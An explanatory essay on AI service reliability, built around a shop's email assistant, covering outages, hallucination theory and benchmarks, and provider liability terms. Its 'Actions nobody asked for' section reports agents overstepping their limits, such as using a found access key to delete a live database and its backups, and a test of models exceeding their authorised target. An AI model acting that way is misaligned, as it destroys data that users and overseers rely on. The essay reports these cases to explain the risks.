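Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied companies that host open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Using data from the last quarter of 2025, they found that some services returned code 200, which signals success, with an error message or an empty response. Others returned code 400, which signals a faulty request, when the fault was on the server.

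If the shop's code checked only for a 200 status code, it might send the lamp buyer a blank email or an error message. It would also record the task as finished, so nobody would follow up.

Wrong status codes can also distort uptime figures. Ranganathan and colleagues calculate reliability as the share of valid requests that succeed, excluding problems caused by the customer. An error returned with code 200 would therefore count as a success, and a server fault returned with code 400 would be left out. A provider could publish a figure that was much too high without meaning to mislead anyone.

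Li and colleagues describe the false successes as very frequent but don't publish the number of requests. Their results show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and they don't cover closed models such as Claude or GPT. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, the service that collected the data and routes requests between providers, so they have an interest in showing that providers differ.

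The shop can largely solve this problem with ordinary code that checks each response before acting on it. If the response contains neither a non-empty reply nor a complete tool call, the code can treat it as a failure. This check catches missing answers but doesn't detect false ones.

### Backups that fail together

Engineers usually improve availability by adding a spare. If two services each have 99.9% uptime, fail independently and can replace each other instantly, both will be down for only a millionth of the time (0.001<sup>2</sup>), or 2.6 seconds a month. Few arrangements come close to this, because the two services usually share something that can fail.

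Suppose the main service and its spare both reach the internet through the same network company, which has 99.95% uptime. When that company's network fails, for about 22 minutes a month, both are unreachable. Adding more spares behind the same network wouldn't help.

A fault of this kind affected OpenAI's websites on 18 November 2025. OpenAI reported that an outside networking provider had rolled out a faulty configuration, and some users got errors for about three hours until the provider reversed it. The API and the phone apps kept working. The furniture shop's assistant could have kept answering email, but the shop's staff might have been unable to open the website where they manage their API account.

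Products from one company often share systems beyond the network, so they can fail together. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that all three had errors on 25 July, in OpenAI's fourth incident in four days. If the shop had planned for staff to paste shoppers' questions into ChatGPT when the API failed, that backup could have failed too. The 23 November incident at Anthropic affected models of every size, so switching from an expensive Claude model to a cheaper one would have been a poor backup.

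The channel a provider uses to announce outages can also fail. For about three hours on 14 August 2026, some users could not reach Anthropic's status page because of a problem with its security certificate.

A surge in demand can weaken even backups that share no equipment. On AI Ping, requests peaked between 3 and 4 p.m. Beijing time and were lowest early in the morning. Providers that serve the same region are therefore likely to be busy at the same hours, when an overload is most likely and spare capacity is scarcest. If a large provider fails then, many of its customers may turn to the same few alternatives within minutes. Ranganathan and colleagues found a similar problem inside Microsoft's own service, where the supply of spare GPUs limited how well engineers could move work away from faulty machines.

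### Deliberate interruption

Some interruptions come from denial-of-service attacks, in which someone gives a system so much work that it can't serve its real users. Language models are an attractive target because one long request can use far more computing time than loading a web page does, so an attacker may need fewer requests.

Chen and colleagues describe an incident at Microsoft in which a malicious user got around a limit on the size of batches sent to an image model because the service didn't check the size properly. Engineers blocked the user and made the service enforce a maximum. In other cases, a single customer overloaded a service without any reported malice, and engineers temporarily limited how fast that customer could send requests. Both kinds of incident look much the same to other users waiting for an answer.

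Rate limits protect a shared service by refusing some customers' requests, usually with code 429. When bursts of demand overwhelmed Microsoft's vision and reasoning models, engineers capped the amount of waiting work and limited individual clients. The service became stable again, but requests from customers who exceeded the limits still failed. A provider that promised every customer uninterrupted service could not refuse requests to protect the service.

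An attacker could use up the shop's allowance by flooding it with junk email, because each message causes several requests to the provider. The lamp buyer would then have to wait. The shop can reduce the damage by filtering obvious junk before it reaches the model and by reserving part of the allowance for people with recent orders, but it can't eliminate the risk as long as strangers can email it.

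Companies also interrupt services on purpose to protect data. When Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token in August 2025, they cut off both the thieves and the companies that used Drift legitimately. The shop would face the same problem if someone stole its API key, because cancelling the key would stop its assistant until staff installed a new one. In these cases availability conflicts with confidentiality, and a company that had unconditionally promised uninterrupted service would have to leave the thief's access in place.

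Automatic account controls can also block customers who have done nothing wrong. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 2 December 2026* (2026) describes a problem lasting 1 hour and 14 minutes in which some Anthropic customers remained locked out after buying credit because their purchases took too long to register. During such a fault, paying customers can lose access to a model even while it is working.

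### What a second provider would fix

The shop could set up its application to use another company's model whenever the first one fails. Whether this helps depends on the fault.

| Fault | Effect of having a second model provider |
|---|---|
| Errors across all Claude models | The assistant keeps working if the second provider has room |
| Delayed credit at the first provider | The assistant keeps working if the shop has credit at the second |
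| An error reported as a success | No help unless the shop's code detects the error |
| A surge in demand everywhere | Little help, because both providers may refuse requests |
| A flood of junk email | More capacity, but also a larger bill |
| A failed order database or mail server | No help |
| Revoked access to customer records | No help |

In the earlier example, the assistant was unavailable for about 6.7 hours a month, including 3.9 hours caused by the model provider. Adding a second provider, also with 99.46% uptime, would reduce those 3.9 hours to just over a minute if the two failed independently. The other four services would still cause about 2.9 hours of downtime. A second provider is therefore worth considering, but the shop would then gain more from improving its own server and database than from adding a third provider.

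Switching to another provider is also harder than changing an address in the code. Li and colleagues tested 18 providers and found that, on average, 12.2 offered each open-weight model through an OpenAI-style interface, but only 3.6 offered it through an Anthropic-style one. A shop that wrote its code for the Anthropic format would have fewer alternatives, or would have to maintain code that translates between the formats. The second provider may also accept less text at once, so a long exchange with a shopper that worked before could fail there. Providers also differed in speed, with some slow on fewer than 0.3% of requests and others on nearly 5%.

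A model can behave differently on two hosts even under the same name, because a host can compress it to save memory, change its settings or add its own safety filters. So the shop needs to test its assistant on the backup before an outage, and again when either provider changes something.

A backup can reduce security even as it improves availability. The shop would have another API key to protect and another company receiving its shoppers' details. The backup model may also be much easier to manipulate, since models differ widely in how well they resist injections. An attacker could see an outage on a public status page and send hostile emails while the backup was answering. The shop can limit this danger by letting the backup look up return dates and draft replies, but not change orders.

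Email has a simpler solution. The shop can store each message in a queue and remove it only after the assistant or an employee has answered. If the model is unavailable, the message stays in the queue, and after two hours the software passes it to staff. The shop could then guarantee that no stored message leaves the queue unanswered, assuming that the queue software is correct and its storage survives. It could not promise an answer within a minute, as a live chat would need. With this queue and no second provider, a shopper who wrote about her lamp at the start of the 23 November incident would probably have received her answer a little over an hour late.

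## Errors in answers and actions

The queue ensures that somebody answers the lamp buyer, but the answer may still be wrong, even with no attacker and every server running. The furniture shop's assistant could fail her in four ways:

- It tells her, without searching, that the maker has never recalled the lamp, which is false.
- It searches the web and relies on a safety page that the maker wrote before the recall.
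- It finds the current notice, which covers lamps made before March, and tells her that it covers all of them.
- She asks whether she can return the lamp, and the assistant books a courier to collect it.

These errors need different remedies. A better search engine would not prevent the third, and a model with complete information about lamps could still book the courier.

### Why models state falsehoods

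Researchers call a model's plausible but false statements hallucinations. For the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them OpenAI researchers, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such errors to two stages of training.

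In the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge collection of writing which text is probable. It can learn spelling and grammar this way because they follow patterns, but a person's birthday is arbitrary, so the model can't work it out if the training text never mentions it.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with sorting. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen falsehoods. A model can sort them by accepting every statement to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold. The paper proves that

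error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − *V*/*E* − *δ*

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and the sorting error is the share of the mixture it sorts wrongly. *V*/*E* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, *δ*, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the text it learned from, and the first stage of training tends to make it small. A model that sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly should therefore get at least about 20% of its own wrong.

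The paper also estimates how many facts a model will get wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage. This builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many facts appear only once, many more probably don't appear at all. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in many places, but they are more likely to be wrong about the recall of an obscure lamp, which may appear in a single notice.

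The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors, so real models may do worse. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier version of the theory counted anything in the source of the training text as a fact, whether or not it was true. By that standard, a model that repeats a returns policy the shop dropped last year has not hallucinated, even though a shopper who relies on it could miss the deadline for returns.

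The second stage of training is meant to turn this text predictor into a reliable assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after it because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

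The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a 90% threshold, the deduction is 9 points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so abstaining would be better.

The argument about grading is plausible but less firmly established than the one about rare facts. The paper proves that guessing maximises scores on such tests, but it does not measure how much of a finished model's guessing comes from them.

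### Can a model simply abstain?

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that this theory makes hallucinations inevitable. A program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and responded to everything else with "I don't know". The theorem doesn't rule out such a program, because it applies only to models whose probabilities match their training text.

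The furniture shop could build such a program for its returns policy. If the stored answers were correct and the code worked, the shop could guarantee that the program never misstated the policy. But the program couldn't help a shopper whose lamp flickers unless somebody had stored an answer about flickering lamps.

A language model can be more selective about which questions it declines to answer, but only when something indicates that its answer may be wrong. When hundreds of websites repeat a myth, there may be no such indication.

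### Hallucination rates in autumn 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that is intended to measure how often models guess. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and its main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and doesn't penalise abstaining. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

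The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula doesn't include correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

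*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That is nearly fifteen times the 4% that *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives for Gemini 4 Argon. The table lists the rate separately from the share of all questions that models got wrong. Some entries are calculated from the published scores, so rows may not add up to exactly 100%.

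| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Fable 5.2 had a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered many more questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2, which implies that Astra got roughly 12% to 21% of all questions wrong.

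These figures are not predictions of how often the shop's assistant would be wrong, because the questions are deliberately hard. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish one model from another and revised others, so older rates, such as Argon's 15% on the previous version, aren't comparable. Rates also vary with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% with high reasoning effort and 4% with medium.

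Other companies use "hallucination rate" for different measurements. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and later that day gave 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for the same model, down from 92% for its predecessor. A buyer who compared OpenAI's 2% with Argon's 4% would be comparing two unrelated numbers.

The September results also give an idea of how many correct answers are lost when a model abstains more often. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon answered 50% of questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Based on their hallucination rates, Argon answered about 7.5% wrong and GPT-6 Astra about 19%. Over 1,000 questions, Argon would give 130 fewer correct answers than GPT-6 Astra and about 114 fewer wrong ones. Some of that gap may reflect how much the models know rather than how readily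 they abstain.

Their overall scores were almost equal, 42 and 43, because the test weights a wrong answer as heavily as a correct one. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, Argon is clearly better. That weighting seems right for advice about a faulty lamp, where wrongly saying "it's safe" could lead to a fire, while "I don't know" only passes the email to an employee. The shop might prefer the model that guesses when a customer wants a matching lampshade.

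### False sources and misread sources

Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which letting a model search for information it lacked reduced hallucinations, but they caution that search doesn't eliminate them. If the search finds nothing conclusive, a model trained to guess may still guess.

A search engine can also return out-of-date pages that match the query. The maker's old safety page may match "lamp recall" perfectly, and the shopper then gets a false answer even if the assistant reports the page accurately. The shop can lower this risk by restricting searches to official recall lists and showing the date of each page, but it can't make the maker update its website.

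Even when the source is correct, the model can misreport it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, although the word was in the question and has only one D. The error arises partly because the model receives the word as a few tokens instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better models can therefore avoid some of these errors, but they have more chances to make one when they report a more complicated source, such as a recall notice with three date ranges and two exceptions.

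In a 2025 test by the European Broadcasting Union, AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases evaluated, across languages and regions, according to the data graphics site Voronoi. Assistants may have improved since then, and the figure doesn't distinguish between bad sources and misread ones. It does show that access to professionally edited news is not enough to make an assistant's account of it reliable.

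An omission can mislead as much as a false statement. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of software questions because it was more likely to omit key facts. If the shop's assistant tells the lamp buyer that she has two weeks left to return the lamp but omits that she needs the original box, the shop may refuse her return even though every sentence in the reply is true.

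### Actions nobody asked for

An agent's mistake can do damage before anyone has time to check it. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. A blog post, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), identifies the company as PocketOS and the agent as Cursor, running on a Claude Opus model. By Smith's account, the agent was doing routine work when it found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups.

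A single false assumption can lead an AI system to destroy data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy in July and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Developers routinely wipe test databases, so the command would have looked normal to anyone who shared the assumption.

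Agents can also do damage during tasks that are neither technical nor risky. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products that protect company data, so it has a financial interest in the subject. The count can't show how likely such damage is, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident.

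OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on one kind of overreach, but the test doesn't cover easy tasks such as renumbering pages.

AutomationBench-AA tests AI agents on ordinary office work in simulated business software, and counts only the objectives they complete without breaking the task's rules. The best model in Artificial Analysis' September results, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 78%. A missed objective may only mean that work was left unfinished, but in a real company someone would have to notice it.

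Giving the assistant a database account that can't delete records would rule out some of these actions. Backups should require a key that the assistant never has. The shop can add a delay to actions the assistant does need. For example, a cancellation could take effect after 24 hours, and the shop could immediately email the shopper a link to undo it. The assistant could still request a cancellation by mistake, but she would have a chance to stop it before it took effect.

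### Why the same question gets different answers

The three wrong birthdays came from one model and one prompt. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a 70% probability after the lamp buyer's question and "no" has 30%, about three in ten shoppers who send the same email will get "no". A different early token can also change the rest of the reply.

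A developer can often set the software to pick the most probable token every time, which reduces the variation but may not eliminate it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other customers' requests the provider is processing in the same batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the software picks. The answer can also change if the provider updates the model or the search returns different pages.

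Some benchmarks account for this variation. In one data-analysis test, Artificial Analysis runs each of the 80 tasks five times, and a model gets credit for a task only if all five attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, would pass only 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%, of such tasks. For a shop that answers the same question every day, this is a better measure than a single run, which may succeed by luck.

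Variation between answers to the same question can also help to detect errors. Three random guesses at a birthday would all agree only once in about 133,000 cases, so conflicting answers are a good sign that the model is guessing. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is true. A model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it every time, and a setting that makes a model always give the same answer can make it repeat a wrong one.

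### What the shop's own tests would miss

Before launch, the shop could run the assistant on 500 old emails and have staff check every reply. If all 500 replies were correct, the error rate would be below about 0.6%, by the same calculation as for Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. A shop that receives 20,000 emails a year could still send up to 120 wrong replies.

Even that limit holds only if future emails resemble the old ones. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts among the causes of errors. They suggest that a question such as "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in the training text and may lead some models to answer wrongly. The shop's emails will change when it starts selling cots or when a news report frightens people about lamp batteries. The correct answers change too. A test from May that marks "no recall" as correct becomes wrong on the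 day the maker announces a recall.

Sometimes the email doesn't contain enough information to determine the correct answer. If the shopper has bought two lamps and writes "my lamp", an accurate reply about the wrong lamp is still an error. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory because nobody can judge them from the prompt and response alone. The assistant could ask which lamp she means, but a test that expects a definite answer might mark that as a failure.

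### Results that a program can check

Some outputs don't need a test in advance, because ordinary code can check every one before the shopper receives it.

| Output | Check on every result | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Last day for a return | Calculate it from the delivery date | The delivery date in the database |
| Order number | Confirm that it belongs to the sender | The shopper may mean another order |
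| Quotation from a recall notice | Find the exact words on the fetched page | The page may be outdated, or the quotation may omit an exception |
| Refund | Compare it with the price paid and earlier refunds | The shopper may not be entitled to it |
| Advice that a lamp is safe | None | The advice itself |

Code can check a result when someone can state exactly what makes it correct and the code has the information to apply that rule. Proofs and arithmetic meet both conditions. Software meets them only partly, because automatic tests can confirm correct output only for the inputs they try.

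An agent's actions are harder to check in real use than in benchmarks. Artificial Analysis describes EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, a set of 1,117 simulated business tasks in which a program inspects the databases after the agent has finished. This works because the test's makers decided beforehand what the databases should contain. The shop has no predetermined correct result for a new email, so it can only enforce rules that apply to every order, such as never refunding more than the shopper paid.

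Where no exact rule exists, the shop could have a second model check the first one's reply. That may catch many errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that benchmarks graded this way may sometimes score a wrong answer as correct.

The shop can therefore guarantee the return date more easily than the rest of the reply. Its code can calculate the date and insert it into a fixed sentence that the model can't edit. But the model could still contradict that sentence elsewhere in the reply, for instance by adding that there is no hurry. To prevent this, the shop would have to send only fixed text about returns. An employee who can phone the manufacturer should answer whether a flickering lamp is safe to use.

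## Warranty disclaimers, service level agreements and the limits the law sets

Suppose the assistant tells the lamp buyer that she has two weeks left to return her lamp, when the return period has already ended. Either the shop takes the lamp back at its own expense, or she has to keep a lamp she doesn't want. The shop might feel that the provider should pay, since its model made the mistake. Whether the provider has to pay depends on its contract with the shop and on the laws that override contracts.

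### What the terms mean

A warranty is a promise about the quality of what someone sells. The seller makes an express warranty in words, for example by printing on a box that a lamp takes bulbs of up to 60 watts. The law adds an implied warranty even if nobody states it. In American sales law, goods from a regular dealer carry an implied warranty of merchantability, a promise that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the dealer knows the buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the dealer's judgement, the goods must usually suit that purpose too.

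A disclaimer removes warranties. Under "as is" terms, the buyer accepts the product with its faults. Under "as available" terms, the customer may use the service when it works, but the provider doesn't promise that it will work at any given time.

Most contracts also limit what a party owes after it breaks a promise or acts carelessly. An exclusion removes liability for certain kinds of loss, typically "indirect" or "consequential" ones such as lost profits. A liability cap sets the most a party will pay in total. Under an indemnity, by contrast, one party promises to cover the other's losses, usually from claims by outsiders.

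A shop that wants compensation must show that the provider broke a promise or a legal duty, that the shop's loss isn't of an excluded kind, and that the amount is below the cap.

### Clause by clause

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to the API, and so to the furniture shop. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since October 2025, apply to individuals who use the Claude app. OpenAI likewise has *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals outside Europe and a separate Services Agreement for businesses. A 2025 version of that agreement capped liability at a year's payments, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports the same cap in the version dated 1 January 2026.

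Developers who use Google's models through the Gemini API accept two sets of terms. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (Google, 2026) cover matters specific to AI, while the general API terms, last modified in November 2021 (Google, 2021), cover warranties and liability.

| Terms | Security | Interruptions and errors | Third-party services | Liability cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | No warranty | No warranty of availability, reliability or accuracy | At the user's own risk | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
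| Anthropic, business | Reasonable care with the customer's confidential content | No warranty that the service is error-free or uninterrupted | No responsibility | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI, consumer | No warranty that content will be secure | No warranty that the service is uninterrupted, accurate or error free | No responsibility | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, business | A listed set of security measures | Works in all material respects as documented, but with no promise of accuracy | No responsibility, even for security failures they cause | 12 months' payments |
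| Google, Gemini API | No specific promise | No commitment on reliability or availability | Whoever supplies the content is responsible | Six months' payments |

Google's consumer terms have a slightly higher minimum. According to ConductAtlas' *Liability Cap and Exclusions*, they cap liability at the greater of $200 or 12 months' fees. The Gemini API terms set no minimum, so a developer who has paid no fees because they use only the free allowance could recover nothing where the law permits such a clause.

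Customers get even less protection with experimental features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is smaller, while OpenAI accepts no liability for its own. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* generally restrict previews to evaluation and testing, with exceptions for a list of models. A shop that builds its assistant on a beta connector may therefore have almost no claim if the connector leaks the shop's order data.

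The newest clauses concern agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for its agents' actions and purchases and require them to supervise the agents to a degree that suits the task. Google makes developers "solely responsible" for what its agentic services do and forbids them from automatically bypassing requests for human confirmation. Such a clause relies on human approval for legal purposes, despite the problem of approval fatigue.

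Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms also make the shop responsible for all activity under its account. If a thief copies the shop's API key and runs up a £3,000 bill, the contract gives the shop no right to a refund, regardless of who leaked the key.

These documents differ more than their similar vocabulary suggests. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) found substantial variation among five providers' terms. The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms shows how much a single exception can matter and to whom.

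Suppose a shop pays a provider £400 a month. An intruder gets into the provider's servers because the provider neglected its own security rules, and copies the shop's conversations with customers. The shop spends £10,000 on lawyers and letters to customers, and loses £30,000 in profits when customers stay away.

Anthropic excludes lost profits, so at most the £10,000 would count, and the cap reduces this to a year's fees, or £4,800. OpenAI lifts its exclusion of indirect losses when it breaches its security measures or its duty of confidentiality, so all £40,000 could count. But unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully, the cap still applies and the shop again gets £4,800. OpenAI's exception would help a bigger customer. A company with the same losses that paid £25,000 a year could recover £25,000 from OpenAI and £10,000 from Anthropic.

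### What providers do promise

The business terms contain some real commitments. OpenAI promises to follow its security measures and to give customers its latest independent audit reports on request, up to once a year. If OpenAI materially weakens those measures, the customer may end the contract but has only five business days to decide. Anthropic promises to protect a customer's confidential information at least as carefully as its own, and with at least reasonable care.

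These are promises about conduct, so a provider that takes every measure on its list keeps its promise even if someone breaks in, just as a doctor can treat a patient competently without curing them. OpenAI's warranty that its services will conform to their documentation is closer to a promise of results, but OpenAI writes the documentation and so decides which results it promises.

A promise to give notice of a breach is also a promise about conduct, and the law requires that notice whatever the contract contains. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and has a near-identical British version, a provider that handles personal data on the shop's behalf must tell the shop about a breach without undue delay. The shop must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

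Both companies make their strongest promise about intellectual property. They agree to defend business customers against claims that the service or its output infringes someone's rights, and neither applies its liability cap to this indemnity. The indemnity excludes some claims, such as those arising from combining the output with someone else's technology.

Large buyers can get stronger warranties. On a US government purchasing schedule, Google warrants that, for 60 days, its cloud services will perform substantially as described, but it still disclaims any warranty that their use will be error-free or uninterrupted.

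### A service credit beside the loss

A service level agreement (SLA) sets a target, such as 99.9% monthly uptime, and a remedy if the provider misses it. Cloud companies usually sell SLAs with particular plans. OpenAI has committed to 99.9% uptime for customers who reserve capacity through its Scale Tier, and Microsoft has made the same commitment for OpenAI's models on Azure. Google Cloud publishes separate SLAs for individual services. Anthropic's standard business terms include no uptime target.

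The usual remedy is a service credit, a discount on a later bill. Suppose the shop's provider uses a common kind of scale, crediting 10% of the monthly fee when uptime falls below 99.9% and 25% when it falls below 99%. The model fails for eight hours on the Saturday of a sale. Uptime for the month is 98.9%, so the shop gets a credit of £100, which is 25% of its £400 monthly fee.

| The shop's loss | Amount |
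|---|---|
| Two temporary workers for eight hours at £15 an hour | £240 |
| Ten lost sofa sales at £90 profit each | £900 |
| Total loss | £1,140 |
| Service credit | £100 |

The credit covers less than a tenth of the loss. SLAs usually make credits the only remedy for downtime and require the customer to claim them by a deadline. A shop that leaves the provider may have no later bill to apply the credit to.

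Credits do more to motivate the provider than to compensate the customer. If 100,000 customers like the shop each claim £100, each recovers little, but the outage costs the provider £10 million, which is a good reason to buy spare capacity.

The definition of downtime can matter more than the uptime target. An older SLA for Google's data-processing service Dataflow counts downtime only when more than 5% of requests fail, as measured on Google's servers. After an error, the customer's software must wait at least a second before trying again, and the wait grows to 32 seconds if errors continue.

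If a model provider used that definition, 4% of requests could fail all month without counting as downtime. The shop's assistant needs three requests to answer an email, so about 11.5% of its attempts would fail if it never retried, and the shop would receive no credit. Measuring on the server also leaves out faults in the network between the two companies. Customers therefore need to know how each provider defines and measures downtime before they compare the percentages in SLAs.

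### The case for disclaimers, and the reply

Critics of these terms argue that software companies have sold their products "as is" for decades, so the clauses reflect habit and bargaining power rather than anything special about AI. They also argue that such broad disclaimers leave customers to pay for failures the provider could have prevented, and give providers less reason to prevent them.

The dates and wording of these terms support the view that disclaimers are partly habit. Google's API terms are over a year older than ChatGPT, yet they apply to Google's newest models. An older version of OpenAI's business terms disclaimed any promise that the services would be "uninterrupted, error free, or secure". The 2025 version omits that phrase but keeps "as is", although the services had not become error-free. A disclaimer is therefore very weak evidence about how secure a service is, because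 careful and careless providers would use much the same text.

The disclaimers can be sensible even if providers include them out of habit. Providers have four main reasons for them.

OpenAI attributes inaccurate output to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning". Nobody knows how to guarantee that every answer will be true or that a model will resist every prompt injection, so companies have good reason not to promise either. But that uncertainty is a poor reason to disclaim responsibility for faults in ordinary software, such as ChatGPT's caching bug, which testing could have caught. A company can also promise reasonable care without being certain of the results.

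**Parts outside the provider's control.** A provider can't inspect the shop's code, its connectors or its staff's passwords. If it had to pay for every leak through an assistant built on its model, it would be insuring the shop against the consequences of letting that assistant read every order and email strangers. The shop would also have less reason to write its address rule, a problem insurers call moral hazard.

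Providers' terms also protect them when suppliers they chose fail. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if one of Anthropic's own vendors cuts Anthropic off, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. The customer has no say in choosing that vendor. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that principle, the customer should pay when its own token has needless permissions, and the provider should pay when it picks a careless analytics firm.

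One wrong answer can cause a loss far greater than the provider's fee. Suppose the provider earns 2p from answering an email about a flickering lamp. If the answer is "it's safe to use" and the house burns down, the loss might be £300,000, the revenue from 15 million such emails. Courts have long been reluctant to impose surprising losses of this kind. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to be copied. The English court refused to make the carrier pay the lost profits, because the carrier could not have been expected to know that the mill had no spare.

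Without a cap, the provider would have to charge every customer for such risks, because it can't easily tell which ones are exposed to them. A shop that answers questions about cushions would then subsidise a bank. This is a sound argument for some limit, but not for the level providers have chosen. A cap based on fees gives the least protection to a small business with a lot of sensitive data. If our shop's provider leaked the details of 50,000 shoppers, a £4,800 cap would come to under 10p per person. Providers already negotiate other terms with large customers, and they could sell a higher cap for a higher price.

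Insurance works best when losses are independent. If 10,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing £50,000, about 100 of them will claim each year, almost never more than 130, and the insurer can plan to pay around £5 million. If the losses instead come from one flaw in a model that all the customers share, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £500 million in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer can rely on each year's premiums to cover its claims only when the losses are independent. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies.

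Moving the loss to customers spreads it over 10,000 companies, which may be better than bankrupting the provider they all depend on, but it doesn't make the loss less likely. The customers' own insurers now face the same simultaneous claims. Only the provider can fix the shared flaw, so its incentives matter most in this case.

The copyright indemnities make the last two reasons less convincing. A copyright claim can be worth far more than a customer's fees, and one disputed set of training data could lead to claims against thousands of customers at once. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI accept that risk without a cap. They may do so because they choose the training data and control the legal defence, while a leak often depends on what the customer has connected. That explains why they don't offer unlimited cover for prompt injection, but not why the cap applies to failures in their own servers.

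It is hard to measure how much the disclaimers weaken security. Providers also fear losing customers, and Anthropic made its models much more resistant to browser attacks while its liability stayed capped. But the fear of losing customers only motivates providers to fix defects that customers can see. Few buyers can judge how well a provider separates its customers' data, so they can't reward the provider that does it well. Liability would matter most for these hidden defects.

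The objection is therefore valid against some of the contract terms. A provider can reasonably refuse to guarantee an error-free service, because the guarantee would be false. But capping its liability for its own carelessness at a few months' fees is a commercial choice, and in some places the law doesn't allow it.

### One company, different rights in Europe

OpenAI makes different promises about the same chatbot in the US and Europe. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK and Switzerland, OpenAI promises to provide its services "with reasonable skill and care". For consumers, these terms omit the "as is" clause and the $100 liability cap found in the US terms. An addendum for people who use the service for business restores two limits on liability, excluding indirect losses and capping liability at 12 months' fees or $100.

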